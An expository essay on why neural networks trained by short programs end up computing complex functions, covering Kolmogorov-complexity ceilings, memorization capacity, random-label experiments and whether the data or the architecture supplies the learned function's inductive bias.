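# Why simple architectures trained on data produce functions far more complex than their code

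## Short training code, very large learned functions

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Programmers write a short training procedure that adjusts these numbers until the function's outputs match a set of examples. A large language model (a network that predicts the next piece of a text) can have more than a trillion of these numbers, none of them written by hand. Researchers disagree about where the information in these numbers comes from and why functions found this way so often work on inputs that were not among the examples.

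In February 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *microgpt*, a complete program for training and running a small language model in 200 lines of plain Python, or about 9 kilobytes. (Some sources give 243 lines, the script's length before Karpathy shortened it, according to a remark quoted in *The Illustrated MicroGPT*.) Karpathy holds that those 200 lines contain the whole algorithm, and that everything a company adds to reach full scale is for efficiency.

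The Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download, on 33 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model has 1.6 trillion weights, most of them stored in half a byte each, so the file should take up roughly 0.8 terabytes; *Massive Scale and Efficiency Architecture* gives 865 gigabytes. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported another release on this scale in October. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists a vocabulary of 129,280 tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each token in the training text therefore takes at most 17 bits to store, and all 33 trillion take about 70 terabytes.

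The code is 9 kilobytes, the weights are 865 gigabytes and the text is 70 terabytes. The comparison is a bit unfair, because nobody trained V4-Pro with 200 lines of code. *nanoGPT*, an earlier project of Karpathy's, uses about 600 lines to reproduce a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Those weights take up half a gigabyte at four bytes each. In *nanochat*, Willison (2025) puts Karpathy's full chatbot pipeline at around 8,000 lines. DeepSeek's own code is surely longer, but even a million lines of fifty characters would take up only 50 megabytes, less than a ten-thousandth of the size of the weight file.

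### What the 200 lines do

A network's architecture fixes which numbers the program multiplies and adds, and in what order. In microgpt, the architecture takes the letters of a name so far and outputs 27 probabilities, one for each letter that might come next and one for a marker that begins and ends every name. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers the architecture leaves unspecified. Microgpt has 4,192 of them, and until they have values, the architecture doesn't compute any particular function.

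Karpathy's *microgpt.py* begins by drawing all 4,192 parameters at random. A computer generates random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the random seed, so the same seed always gives the same draws. The script sets the seed to 42.

The script then computes the loss, a single number that measures how badly the network is predicting. For each letter, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the letter that actually came next. A network that gives 27 symbols equal probability has a loss of about 3.3, and a network that predicts perfectly has a loss of 0. For each weight, the script calculates how much the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. The list of these values is the gradient. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next example. Karpathy uses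 Adam, a variant that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. After 1,000 steps, with one name per step, the loss has fallen to around 2.37 and the network produces names like "kamon" and "karia".

Only a download address and a few comments in those lines are about names. Running the same code on a file of city names or short poems, as Karpathy suggests, produces a different function.

Producing plausible names that nobody typed in is a small example of generalization, which means doing well on inputs from outside the training set. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the standard definition for classifiers, which are functions that sort inputs into classes. A classifier's empirical error is the share of training examples it misclassifies. Its true risk is the probability that it misclassifies a new example from the same source.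 The generalization gap is the difference between the two, and a classifier generalizes well when both its empirical error and this gap are small.

### Counting bits of content

File size is a poor measure of how much information a file contains. The usual alternative is Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and stops, however long it runs. The 18-character Python line `print("01"*500000)` outputs a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1. A million digits from coin flips almost certainly have no program much shorter than the digits themselves, because there are too few short programs to produce every such string. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) shows that fewer than one string in 2^c can be shortened by c bits or more, so fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by ten bits or more.

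The choice of programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant, which is negligible for terabytes of data. A bigger problem is that nobody can compute K(x) in general. Upper bounds are easy to find, since the length of any program that prints x is one. Finzi and colleagues cite a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin that restricts lower bounds. Within a given formal system, no proof can show that any specific string's complexity exceeds some fixed limit, often no more than a few thousand. So what anyone can prove about the complexity of an actual weight file is mostly an upper bound.

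K(x) also lumps pattern and noise together. A million coin flips have enormous Kolmogorov complexity and nothing in them to learn. A two-part code separates the two by stating a model first and then the data given the model:

L(x) = L(H) − log₂ P(x | H)

Here L(H) is the number of bits it takes to write down the model H, and the second term is the number of bits it takes to write down the data for someone who already has H. If a bent coin comes up heads 900 times in 1,000 flips, writing the flips out plainly takes 1,000 bits. Stating the pattern, "heads nine times in ten", takes about 10 bits, and specifying the particular sequence given that pattern takes about 469 more bits, which are noise, for a total of 479. A model that just lists all the flips saves nothing, because the model itself takes 1,000 bits. The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to pick the model with the shortest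 total.

The second term is the training loss converted from nats to bits. A loss of 2.37 nats per letter is 3.4 bits, compared with 4.75 bits if every letter is given equal probability. The first term is hard to measure fairly when the model is a network.

### A ceiling on what the weights can hold

Anyone who has the training code, the data and the seed can rerun the training and get the same weights. That gives a program for the weights: take the shortest program for each of the three ingredients, and add a few instructions that run the code on the data and the seed. The shortest program for the weights can't be longer than this one, so

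K(weights) ≤ K(training code) + K(data) + K(seed) + c

where the constant c covers the added instructions. It is a case of a general rule that Finzi and colleagues write as K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c. A fixed procedure can't add Kolmogorov complexity beyond its own length.

The argument assumes that training is repeatable. On large clusters it often isn't, because processors add the same numbers in varying orders, which changes the rounding. DeepSeek wrote deterministic routines so that results would match bit for bit. If a run can't be repeated, its random variations count as extra input on the right-hand side. Human feedback and any other outside input count as data.

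For V4-Pro, the right-hand side is 50 megabytes for the code (a generous guess), at most 70 terabytes for the text, and a few bytes for the seed. This upper bound is about eighty times the size of the weight file. Training uses about 350 bits of text per weight, while the file stores each weight in a little over 4 bits. Text is highly redundant, but even if it were compressed tenfold, the bound would still be eight times the size of the file.

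Now take the data away. The right-hand side drops to 50 megabytes, and so does the complexity of any weights the code could produce, even if the file ran to a petabyte. This much the inequality does settle: short code alone cannot supply the bits. If V4-Pro's weights hold more than 50 megabytes of content, the rest came from the data or from chance. (Self-play systems such as AlphaZero, which learn a game from its rules with no outside data, have a very low ceiling and large, capable networks, and that makes some people doubt that K is the right measure.)

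The inequality gives only an upper bound, so a large weight file may contain little information. Microgpt has 4,192 weights, which take up 34 kilobytes because Python stores each in eight bytes. The training script shuffles a list of 32,033 names and uses only the first 1,000, about 7 kilobytes of text. With the seed and 9 kilobytes of code, the upper bound is around 16 kilobytes. The weight file is twice that size, so at least half of it is redundant in Kolmogorov's sense, even if the digits look random.

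A network's weights can also be far more complex than the function they compute. If we set the 432 weights in microgpt's last layer to zero and fill the other 3,760 with truly random bits, the weight file is nearly incompressible, but the function gives every symbol probability 1/27 whatever the input. File size is only an upper bound on the complexity of the weights, and the complexity of the weights plus the architecture's code is only an upper bound on the complexity of the function. Finzi and colleagues decline to measure a network by its stored weights for a similar reason, and warn that the overestimate can be large for big models trained on little data.

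### Many functions fit the same examples

Even if the data supply the bits, they don't determine which function training produces. A yes-or-no function of ten binary variables has 1,024 possible inputs, so a training set of 1,000 different examples covers all but 24 of them. Yet 2^24 functions, nearly 17 million, agree with every example. On any one of the 24 remaining inputs, exactly half of these functions output yes, so the examples don't favour either answer. For images or text, the training set leaves out nearly all possible inputs.

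A learner that does better than chance on the rest must therefore favor some of the functions that fit the data over others, a tendency called its inductive bias. Sterkenburg and colleagues distinguish a restriction bias, which rules out some functions altogether, as when a program considers only straight lines, from a preference bias, which keeps all functions available but ranks them.

Classical learning theory measures the capacity of a class of functions, which is roughly how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary data. Its main theorem is that training error reliably predicts error on new data from the same source, whatever that source is, if and only if the capacity is finite. The guarantee gets stronger as the capacity gets smaller. In neural networks, capacity grows with the number of weights, so on this account a network with far more weights than examples should memorize its training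 set and fail on new data.

### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested that account by training networks on labels that had no relation to the images. They first trained several standard networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes (cats, ships, trucks and so on), with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Then they replaced every training label with one drawn at random and trained the same networks again, with the same optimizer and settings. A picture of a ship might now be labeled "frog", and a network could get it right only by memorizing it.

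The networks memorized nearly all of them. These are the accuracies without any regularization, the standard term for measures that discourage overfitting:

| Network | Weights | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
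| Three hidden layers, fully connected | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer, fully connected | 1,209,866 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy. The CIFAR-10 networks took only a small constant factor longer to fit random labels than true ones, and they could also fit images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without retuning.

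A theorem in the same paper makes this less surprising. A two-layer network with 2n + d weights can match any outputs on n examples of d numbers each. For the paper's cropped version of CIFAR-10, that is about 102,000 weights, and the small Inception network had sixteen times as many.

So capacity alone can't explain generalization. The architecture, the number of weights and the optimizer were the same in both runs, and one run gave a function that works on new photographs while the other gave a useless one. A bound that depends only on the class of functions has to cover both runs, which makes it too weak to say anything about the good one. Regularization doesn't rescue the classical account either. With it switched on, Inception's test accuracy on true labels rose only from 85.75% to 89.05%, and the larger Inception network still fitted about 90% of the random labels on ImageNet. (There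 was one exception: AlexNet with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, failed to converge on random labels.)

The experiment also gives a lower bound on complexity, which the ceiling inequality does not. Anyone with the images and the trained Inception network can recover the 50,000 random labels. Each label carries log₂ 10 bits, about 3.3, so the weights almost certainly hold at least 166,000 bits, or 21 kilobytes. (This is consistent with Chaitin's theorem, which limits proofs about individual strings, because the claim is only about what random draws are likely to give.) The same argument gives no lower bound for the network trained on true labels, since those labels have a pattern and a shorter rule might produce them. Complexity therefore doesn't imply usefulness, because the network trained on random labels has to store a lot of information but is useless for classifying new images.

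The learned function depends on the architecture as well as the data. Inception and the three-layer network have about the same number of weights and were trained on the same photographs. Both fit the true labels perfectly, yet Inception scores 86% on new images and the three-layer network scores 52%. They differ mainly in their wiring, so the architecture must contribute to the inductive bias.

Ten years later, Sterkenburg and colleagues still consider the problem unsolved. They observe that, according to most newer explanations, training selects the simplest of the functions that fit the data. They object that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a class of functions, and that no theorem of that kind connects the simplicity of a single function to its success on new inputs.

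There are five main answers to where the complexity comes from, and they overlap. The first is that it comes from the data, because the weights record patterns in the training set and the code only provides the means of recording them. The second is that the architecture favors simple functions. Under this view, most settings of the weights give simple functions even before training, so a network that fits the data will probably fit it in a simple way. The third is that the optimizer, gradient descent, starts close to a very simple function and adds complexity in steps, only as needed to reduce the loss. The fourth is that learning is a form of compression, in which training searches for a short description of the data and the function grows more complex only where the bits this adds are outweighed by the bits it saves in describing the data. The fifth is that computation itself can create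 complexity. A short program that runs for long enough can produce structure that a learner with limited time has to pick up piece by piece, and what the learner acquires can then be more complex than the program that made the data.

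## The case that complexity comes from the data

Suppose three copies of a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, start from the same random seed. The first is trained on English text, the second on the move records of chess games, and the third on photographs cut into small patches. The code is nearly the same for all three, and only the step that turns words, moves or patches into numbers has to differ. But the first copy learns to continue sentences, the second to continue chess games, and the third to fill in pictures, and each is useless at the other two jobs. These differences must come from the data, since almost nothing else changed.

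The ceiling on Kolmogorov complexity points the same way, since short code can't supply much content by itself.

Many people who find this convincing also claim that the data determine how a model behaves, and that the architecture and optimizer affect only how much compute it takes to reach that behavior. Counting bits doesn't establish this stronger claim, but researchers can test it by changing the data, the architecture or the optimizer while holding the other two fixed.

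### From grammar books to datasets

Halevy, Norvig and Pereira pointed out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009) that an informal, incomplete grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages, or about 5 megabytes at 3,000 characters a page. They doubted that language would ever have a short theory of the kind physics has. They preferred simple models with a lot of data to elaborate models with less, and thought memorization was a good policy for anyone with enough data. In a notice on Google's research blog, Pereira (2009) summarized the article's advice as "embrace complexity".

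Ten years later, Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, reviewed the history of computer chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. In each field, researchers built in their own knowledge, which helped for a while, but general methods using more computation eventually did better. This is mostly a lesson about computation, and chess and Go don't fit well with the view that everything comes from data, because the winning programs relied on search and self-play. But Sutton also concludes that the contents of minds are endlessly complex because the outside world is, so programmers should build in only the methods that can find and capture that complexity. If that is right, we should expect short code and enormous weight files.

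The boldest version of this case is *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (jbetker, 2023), a blog post written after almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI. jbetker writes that nearly all models trained on the same dataset end up at the same point, given enough weights and training time, and that large convolutional networks produce the same images as transformers. jbetker concludes that the dataset alone determines a model's behavior. The post gives no measurements, and its claim depends heavily on what counts as "enough".

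### Changing one ingredient at a time

The gap between Inception and the plain three-layer network on the same photographs (86% against 52%) already seems to count against the bold claim. Inception is a convolutional network, so it applies the same small filters at every position in the picture. It doesn't have to learn separately that a cat in the left corner and a cat in the right corner are both cats.

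More data can make up for much of that head start. Image transformers have far fewer built-in assumptions about images than convolutional networks do. In 2020, Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google found that image transformers did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks when both were trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, but better when both were trained on 300 million. In 2023, Bachmann and colleagues got plain fully connected networks above 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 by training them on millions of other images first.

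For language models, the main experiment is by Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. They collected more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) and recorded two kinds of loss for each. The validation loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text. The test loss measures how badly it predicts the correct answers to benchmark questions. If you plot one against the other, the checkpoints from a single training setup fall along a curve:

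L_test ≈ K · (L_val − E_val)^κ + E_test

E_val and E_test are the lowest losses that a model trained on that data can reach, and K and κ are constants fitted to the points. Longer training or a larger model moves a checkpoint along the curve. The question is which changes put the model on a different curve.

Changing the training data did so every time. Changing the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, had a minor effect, and so did changing the architecture. Model size, context length and optimizer settings had almost none. The architecture result is surprising because the two main designs work so differently. Llama is a transformer, which compares each token with all the earlier ones, while Mamba compresses the earlier text into a running summary of fixed size. These are the losses of models with about 420 million weights after roughly 8 billion tokens:

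| Training data | Architecture | Average validation loss | Loss on MMLU (exam questions) | Average test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Mamba | 3.63 | 2.14 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 2.24 | 4.04 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.51 | 4.70 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | Llama | 3.41 | 4.46 | 4.68 |
| C4 (general web pages) | Mamba | 3.61 | 5.04 | 4.75 |
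| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 5.33 | 4.78 |

Changing the dataset shifts the average test loss by up to 0.87, compared with at most 0.16 for changing the architecture. The Pile models predict ordinary text better on average than the FineWeb-Edu models but do much worse on the questions, so the data changed the relationship between loss on ordinary text and loss on the questions.

Some differences don't show up in the averages. The Llama and Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu both have a loss of 2.90 on held-out text from that dataset. But on the science questions of ARC-Easy, Llama's loss is 5.73 and Mamba's is 5.27.

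The optimizer test was also narrow. Models trained with plain Adam generally failed to converge, so the comparison covered only AdamW, a close variant, with two learning rates, two schedules and two strengths of weight decay. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also mention two possible exceptions. Some public models that use the same weights to read and predict tokens deviated from the expected curve, and earlier work by Saunshi and colleagues found that adding layers gradually during training changes the relationship between loss and accuracy.

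The curve only relates one loss to another, so an architecture can still determine how much data and computation a model needs to reach a given loss. Two models on the same curve may also compute quite different functions, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues do not settle whether they behave alike in detail.

### Later replications and counterexamples

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared the word-by-word predictions of transformers, Mamba models and RWKV models (a recurrent design) at more than 1,400 checkpoints. Three simple measures explained up to 98% of the variation in these predictions: how common a word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to the context. During training, all the models went through the same phases, first matching the frequencies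 of single words and then those of longer and longer sequences.

This is good evidence that architecture matters little, but the same phases also appeared on two different datasets, OpenWebText and The Pile. Both are largely English, so most likely the models' similarities come from the statistics of English and the choice of corpus matters less at this level.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (August 2026) compared two kinds of transformer that rescale their internal numbers at different points in each layer, and found that at equal pretraining loss they were equally accurate on every task tested, at every scale. They differed in how easy they were to tune and probably in how fast the loss falls as the models grow.

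A network's design can affect how quickly its error falls as the amount of data grows. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) cites work by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh on networks that predict the forces between atoms. Some of these networks have a physical symmetry built in, so that rotating the molecule rotates the predicted forces with it. Building in this symmetry changed the exponent that relates error to the amount of data. A fixed multiple of the data can make up for a constant-factor difference in error between two designs, but if their exponents differ, the multiple needed grows as the target error falls.

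The clearest counterexample to jbetker's "nothing else" is *Nexus* (2026), a training method designed to steer the weights towards what the paper calls common minima. A model with 1.2 billion weights trained this way had a pretraining loss within 0.007 of the ordinary version's, but its loss on MMLU was lower by 0.086, about twelve times that difference. Gains were similar at sizes from 130 million to 2.3 billion weights. Both versions were trained on the same data, so "nothing else" is false. The effect is still small next to the gap of more than 2 in MMLU loss between FineWeb-Edu and The Pile in the table above.

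It is also hard to credit each ingredient separately, because the effect of one can depend on another. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) measured how the number of independent directions in a network's internal representation grows as the network gets wider. The optimizer usually affected this growth more than the architectural change did. In a GPT-2 model with 160 million weights, reducing the attention heads from 12 to 6 changed which optimizer ranked first.

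### How much a model can store

If the weights are a record of the data, it should be possible to measure how much they can hold. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) did this in *How much do language models memorize?* using random data, which a model can only memorize. They generated sequences of 64 tokens, drawing each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704 bits, and one sequence does not help to predict another.

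They then trained small GPT-2-style models on sets of these sequences and measured how many bits it took to write out the training set with the model's help. That number is the model's total loss on the set, in bits. The number of memorized bits is the difference:

memorized bits = 704 × (number of sequences) − (code length using the trained model)

A model memorizes all of a small training set. As the set grows, the amount it memorizes levels off at a maximum, which is the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million weights memorized at most about 25 million bits, or 3.1 megabytes, enough for about 36,000 sequences. Across models of 100,000 to 20 million weights, capacity was about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the bits in a weight file hold no memorized data.

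These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the best way to pack the bits. They also depend on what the model stores. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per weight for made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues with random labels and got 0.78. For adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a finished model, *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured at least 2.00 on one model. A range of one to four bits per weight is probably the safest estimate.

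At 3.6 bits per weight, V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion weights could hold 720 gigabytes, though this is a big extrapolation because V4-Pro is 80,000 times larger than the largest model in the random-token experiment. V4-Pro's training text takes up as much as 70 terabytes, or perhaps 7 after good compression. So the model can't have stored its whole training set, and most of the text must be absent from the weights or present only as patterns that many texts share.

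Morris and colleagues observed this on a small scale with web text. To separate memorized sentences from general knowledge, they compared each model with a stronger reference model trained on much more text. If the reference model completes "2^100 =" as well as the trained model does, the ability counts as general knowledge. Only what the trained model predicts better counts as memorization. The models memorized small datasets, but once the dataset exceeded a model's capacity, memorization fell and performance on new text began to improve. One explanation they mention is that a model with no room left for individual examples has to store what the examples have in common.

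Storing facts in a transformer doesn't even require training. In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a formula that turns a list of facts directly into the weights of the feed-forward layers. The formula uses about as few weights as information theory allows. For facts, at least, the content comes from the list, and gradient descent is only one way to put it into the weights.

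### Why rare facts have to be memorized

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, showed that for some kinds of data a learner has to spend capacity on single examples to come close to the lowest possible error.

Feldman's definition of memorization compares two training runs. For an example with input x and label y,

memorization = P(model outputs y on x, trained with the example) − P(model outputs y on x, trained without it)

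The value is near 1 if the model gets the example right only because it was in the training set. (Morris and colleagues count bits, which is a different quantity.)

If there are 10,000 equally common kinds of insect and a training set of 10,000 labeled photographs drawn at random, about 3,700 kinds will appear in it exactly once. These kinds will make up about 37% of all future photographs. If knowing one kind doesn't help you name another, a learner that ignores single examples because they might be flukes can only guess at that 37%, while one that memorizes them will get many of those photographs right.

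In real data, a few kinds are very common and a "long tail" of others is rare. When an odd photograph appears once, the learner can't determine whether its kind will come up again or is so rare that it never will. Feldman argues that in long-tailed data, enough of these kinds come up again to make memorizing all the single examples worthwhile.

Some of what the network stores this way is useless. *SoK* (2023) explains that a mislabeled photograph and the only photograph of a rare species look statistically the same during training, so a learner that memorizes the second will memorize the first too. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that it is unclear how far the theorems apply to ordinary datasets. But Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) argue in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* that a model can combine rare features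 it has memorized to handle combinations it has never seen.

The best argument that complexity comes from the data may be that many facts, such as the names of capital cities, can't be derived from general principles. A model needs more room for each such fact it stores, and no architecture can make the facts much shorter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data.

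### Learning a rule and its exceptions together

English verbs mostly form the past tense with "-ed", but "go" becomes "went". A model of English needs both the rule and the exceptions. Classical learning theory made learning the rule seem to conflict with storing the exceptions, because it gives no guarantee of generalization for a class of functions flexible enough to store arbitrary exceptions.

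Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, found a version of the problem simple enough to solve mathematically. *Physical Review X* published it in November. (They credit a conversation with ChatGPT for the initial idea.)

Each input x is a list of d random numbers. The rule labels x with the sign of w⋆ · x, either +1 or −1, where w⋆ is a hidden list of the same length. A fraction ε of the training examples are "facts", whose labels come from coin flips instead. The learner gets n examples, with no indication of which are facts. It is then tested on applying the rule to new inputs and on recalling the coin-flip labels of the facts it saw.

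A linear learner, which outputs the sign of w · x for some list of numbers w, can't get both the rule and the facts right. If w equals w⋆, the learner gets the rule right and half the facts wrong. Changing w to fit the facts makes the learner less accurate on the rule.

A kernel learner has more room. It scores an input by its similarity to each training example:

f(x) = Σ wᵢ K(ρᵢ), where ρᵢ = x · xᵢ / d

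The kernel K is a fixed function that turns the overlap ρ between two inputs into a similarity. When d is large, two different random inputs have an overlap close to 0, while an input's overlap with itself is close to 1. So only two properties of K matter:

μ₁² = K′(0) and μ⋆² = K(1) − K(0) − K′(0)

The first, the slope at zero, determines how much each training example affects the answers on all other inputs, and the learner picks up the rule through it. The second, the extra similarity an input has only with itself, lets the learner store each fact as a narrow spike on a single training input, which corrects the answer there and changes almost nothing elsewhere.

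How large should the spikes be? For a learner that minimizes squared error with almost no regularization, the best ratio is

μ⋆² / μ₁² = π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1

which is 0.94 when a tenth of the examples are facts and 1.45 when a fifth are. At this ratio the learner recalls every fact and also applies the rule as well as any kernel learner in this family can. With smaller spikes, it needs regularization to do that well on the rule, and the regularization makes it forget some facts. With larger spikes, it recalls every fact but does worse on the rule.

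With ε = 0.1 and about 2.2 examples per dimension (n/d), the kernel learner's best error on the rule is 20.84%, close to the 20.08% that the best possible learner would get. The gap widens with more data because the kernel learner's error falls in proportion to 1/√(n/d), while the optimal error falls in proportion to 1/(n/d). Nobody knows whether a neural network can match the faster rate and still recall the facts.

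Farné and colleagues tried the same task on photographs from CIFAR-10. Cats were labeled +1 and dogs −1, and 1,228 of the 6,144 training images were cars with random labels. With random, untrained features, the setting that classified new cats and dogs best got many of the cars' labels wrong. A trained four-layer convolutional network classified the animals better, and its best setting still reproduced every car's label. The experiment doesn't show how training produced such features, or whether depth was the reason. Cars are also easy to tell apart from cats and dogs, so this may be an easier case than "went", which looks just like the verbs around it.

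Even in the solvable model, the data only partly explain the learned function's complexity. They supply all the content, including w⋆ and every coin flip, but the kernel and the regularization determine how much of each the learner keeps. A linear learner can't recall both, however large its capacity.

### What the data leave open

By the same reasoning as for the three transformers, the gap between Inception and the plain network must come from the architecture, because both were trained on the same photographs.

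A more general objection is that no way of guessing a function's remaining outputs beats chance when averaged over all the functions that fit the examples, as the yes-or-no function with 24 missing inputs illustrated. Learning theorists call results of this kind "no free lunch" theorems. To beat chance, a learner therefore needs an inductive bias that happens to favor the true function. The training data can't supply this bias, because all the candidate functions fit the data equally well.

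The bias may take very few bits to write down, so most of the content could still come from the data. But a few bits of code can change the learned function's output on every input outside the training set.

Defenders of the data account can reply that with enough data the choice of bias stops mattering. Suppose a learner starts by giving every possible function some probability, and the true one gets 2^(−a). After each example, it discards the functions that got it wrong and predicts using the rest, weighted by their probabilities. The probability it assigns to the whole sequence of correct labels is the total starting probability of all functions that fit them, which is at least 2^(−a) because the true function always fits. The learner's total loss is therefore at most a bits, over any number of examples.

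Compare a learner with a = 1,000 and another with a = 10,000. The second has a much worse bias, since it initially gives the truth a probability 2^9,000 times smaller. But after a million examples, their average losses are at most 0.001 and 0.01 bits per example. Trained networks don't literally work this way, though something similar may explain why Llama and Mamba end up so close together.

The calculation also shows where the reply fails. It assumes that the learner starts by giving the true function some probability, but a linear learner gives none to a rule with arbitrary exceptions. It also bounds only the average loss, to which a rare input contributes almost nothing. Two learners can agree on nearly all text and disagree about a disease that the training set mentions once. A larger dataset will add more examples of the old rare cases, but it will also add new rare cases. The average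 also hid a difference in *Nexus*, where pretraining loss was almost the same as the baseline's but loss on exam questions was not.

The hardest case is when two rules agree on nearly all the training data but give different answers on new data. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) describes how a network often learns a simple rule that fits most of the examples and memorizes the exceptions. If that rule rests on a coincidence in the training set, the exceptions are the only evidence against it, and memorizing them brings the training loss to zero. The loss then no longer pushes the network towards the better rule, and more data with the same coincidence won't necessarily help.

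## The case that the architecture favours simple functions before training

When two rules both fit the training data, something other than the data must determine which one the network learns. The architecture could favour the simpler one if most settings of the weights compute simple functions. Researchers can check whether they do by drawing weights at random, without any training.

### A network with 128 possible inputs

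Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, gave the name "parameter-function map" to the mapping from a network's weights to the function it computes. They studied it on a network that reads seven bits, passes them through two layers of 40 units and outputs one bit. Seven bits have 2^7 = 128 possible values, so a string of 128 bits, listing the output for each input in a fixed order, describes the whole function. There are 2^128 such strings, or about 3.4 × 10^38.

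Drawing the weights at random 100 million times and recording the function from each draw gave an estimate of the prior over functions, which is the probability of each function before any training. Many functions came up repeatedly. If every function were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10^−39, and the chance of getting any function twice in 100 million draws would be around 10^−23. A function that appears once in a million draws is more than 10^32 times as common as it would be if all functions were equally likely.

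The network can represent functions that random weights rarely produce. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained it on 1,000 functions picked uniformly at random, it fitted every one perfectly.

If you rank the functions from most to least common, each one's probability is roughly proportional to 1/rank, a pattern called Zipf's law. For this network, that would give the top function a probability of about 1% and the thousandth about 1 in 90,000. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) cautions that sampling reaches only a tiny fraction of the functions, and that those it reaches are far more common than average.

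### Why common functions have to be simple

The common functions were also the simple ones. Valle Pérez and colleagues explain this with a bound adapted from the coding theorem of Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

P(f) is the probability that random weights give the function f, and K(f) is an estimate of the Kolmogorov complexity of the 128-bit string that represents f. The constants a and b depend on the map and on how one estimates K(f). When b is small, the bound is roughly 2^(−aK(f)).

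The original theorem is about a general-purpose computer that runs coin flips as its program. A particular program of K bits comes up with probability 2^(−K), so outputs with short programs appear often. A neural network isn't a general-purpose computer, but an argument much like the ceiling on K(weights) still gives an upper bound. Anyone with the code for the architecture and for the random draw can work out the probability of every function and give the likelier ones shorter code words. A function with probability P then needs about −log₂ P bits. The code and the code word together describe the function completely, so

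K(f) ≤ −log₂ P(f) + K(code) + c

and therefore P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + K(code) + c). Because the code is short, any function that random weights produce often must have a short description.

For strings of only 128 bits, the constants are probably larger than K, in which case the theorem strictly proves nothing. Valle Pérez and colleagues concede that the bound isn't fully rigorous for short strings and rely on the measured frequencies. K can't be computed, so they replaced it with a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, the method behind zip files. It reads a string from left to right and counts the new patterns, finding far fewer in 128 zeros than in a string of coin flips. Using this measure, they fitted a ≈ 0.38 and b ≈ 0, so every 2.6 units of extra complexity halve the highest probability a function can have.

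The bound keeps complex functions rare, but it doesn't make any particular simple function common. An architecture that output 0 whatever its weights would satisfy the bound while giving every other simple function a probability of zero. A more realistic case is parity, the function that outputs 1 when the number of 1s in the input is odd. A one-line program can compute it, but standard networks have trouble with functions like parity, where flipping any single input bit changes the answer. Valle Pérez and colleagues cite evidence that functions found by random sampling usually lie close to the bound, but this evidence doesn't cover simple functions that sampling never finds.

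### What stacking layers does

*Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* (Fink, 2026) analyses a small machine that makes it easier to see how the bias arises. The machine has three functions, each with two yes-or-no inputs. Two of them, g₁ and g₂, both read the inputs a and b, and the third, f, reads their outputs. Each can be any of the 16 possible functions of two yes-or-no inputs, so the machine has 16³ = 4,096 settings but only 16 possible overall functions. Of these settings, 680, or 17%, produce "always yes", compared with 6% if the settings were spread evenly across the functions.

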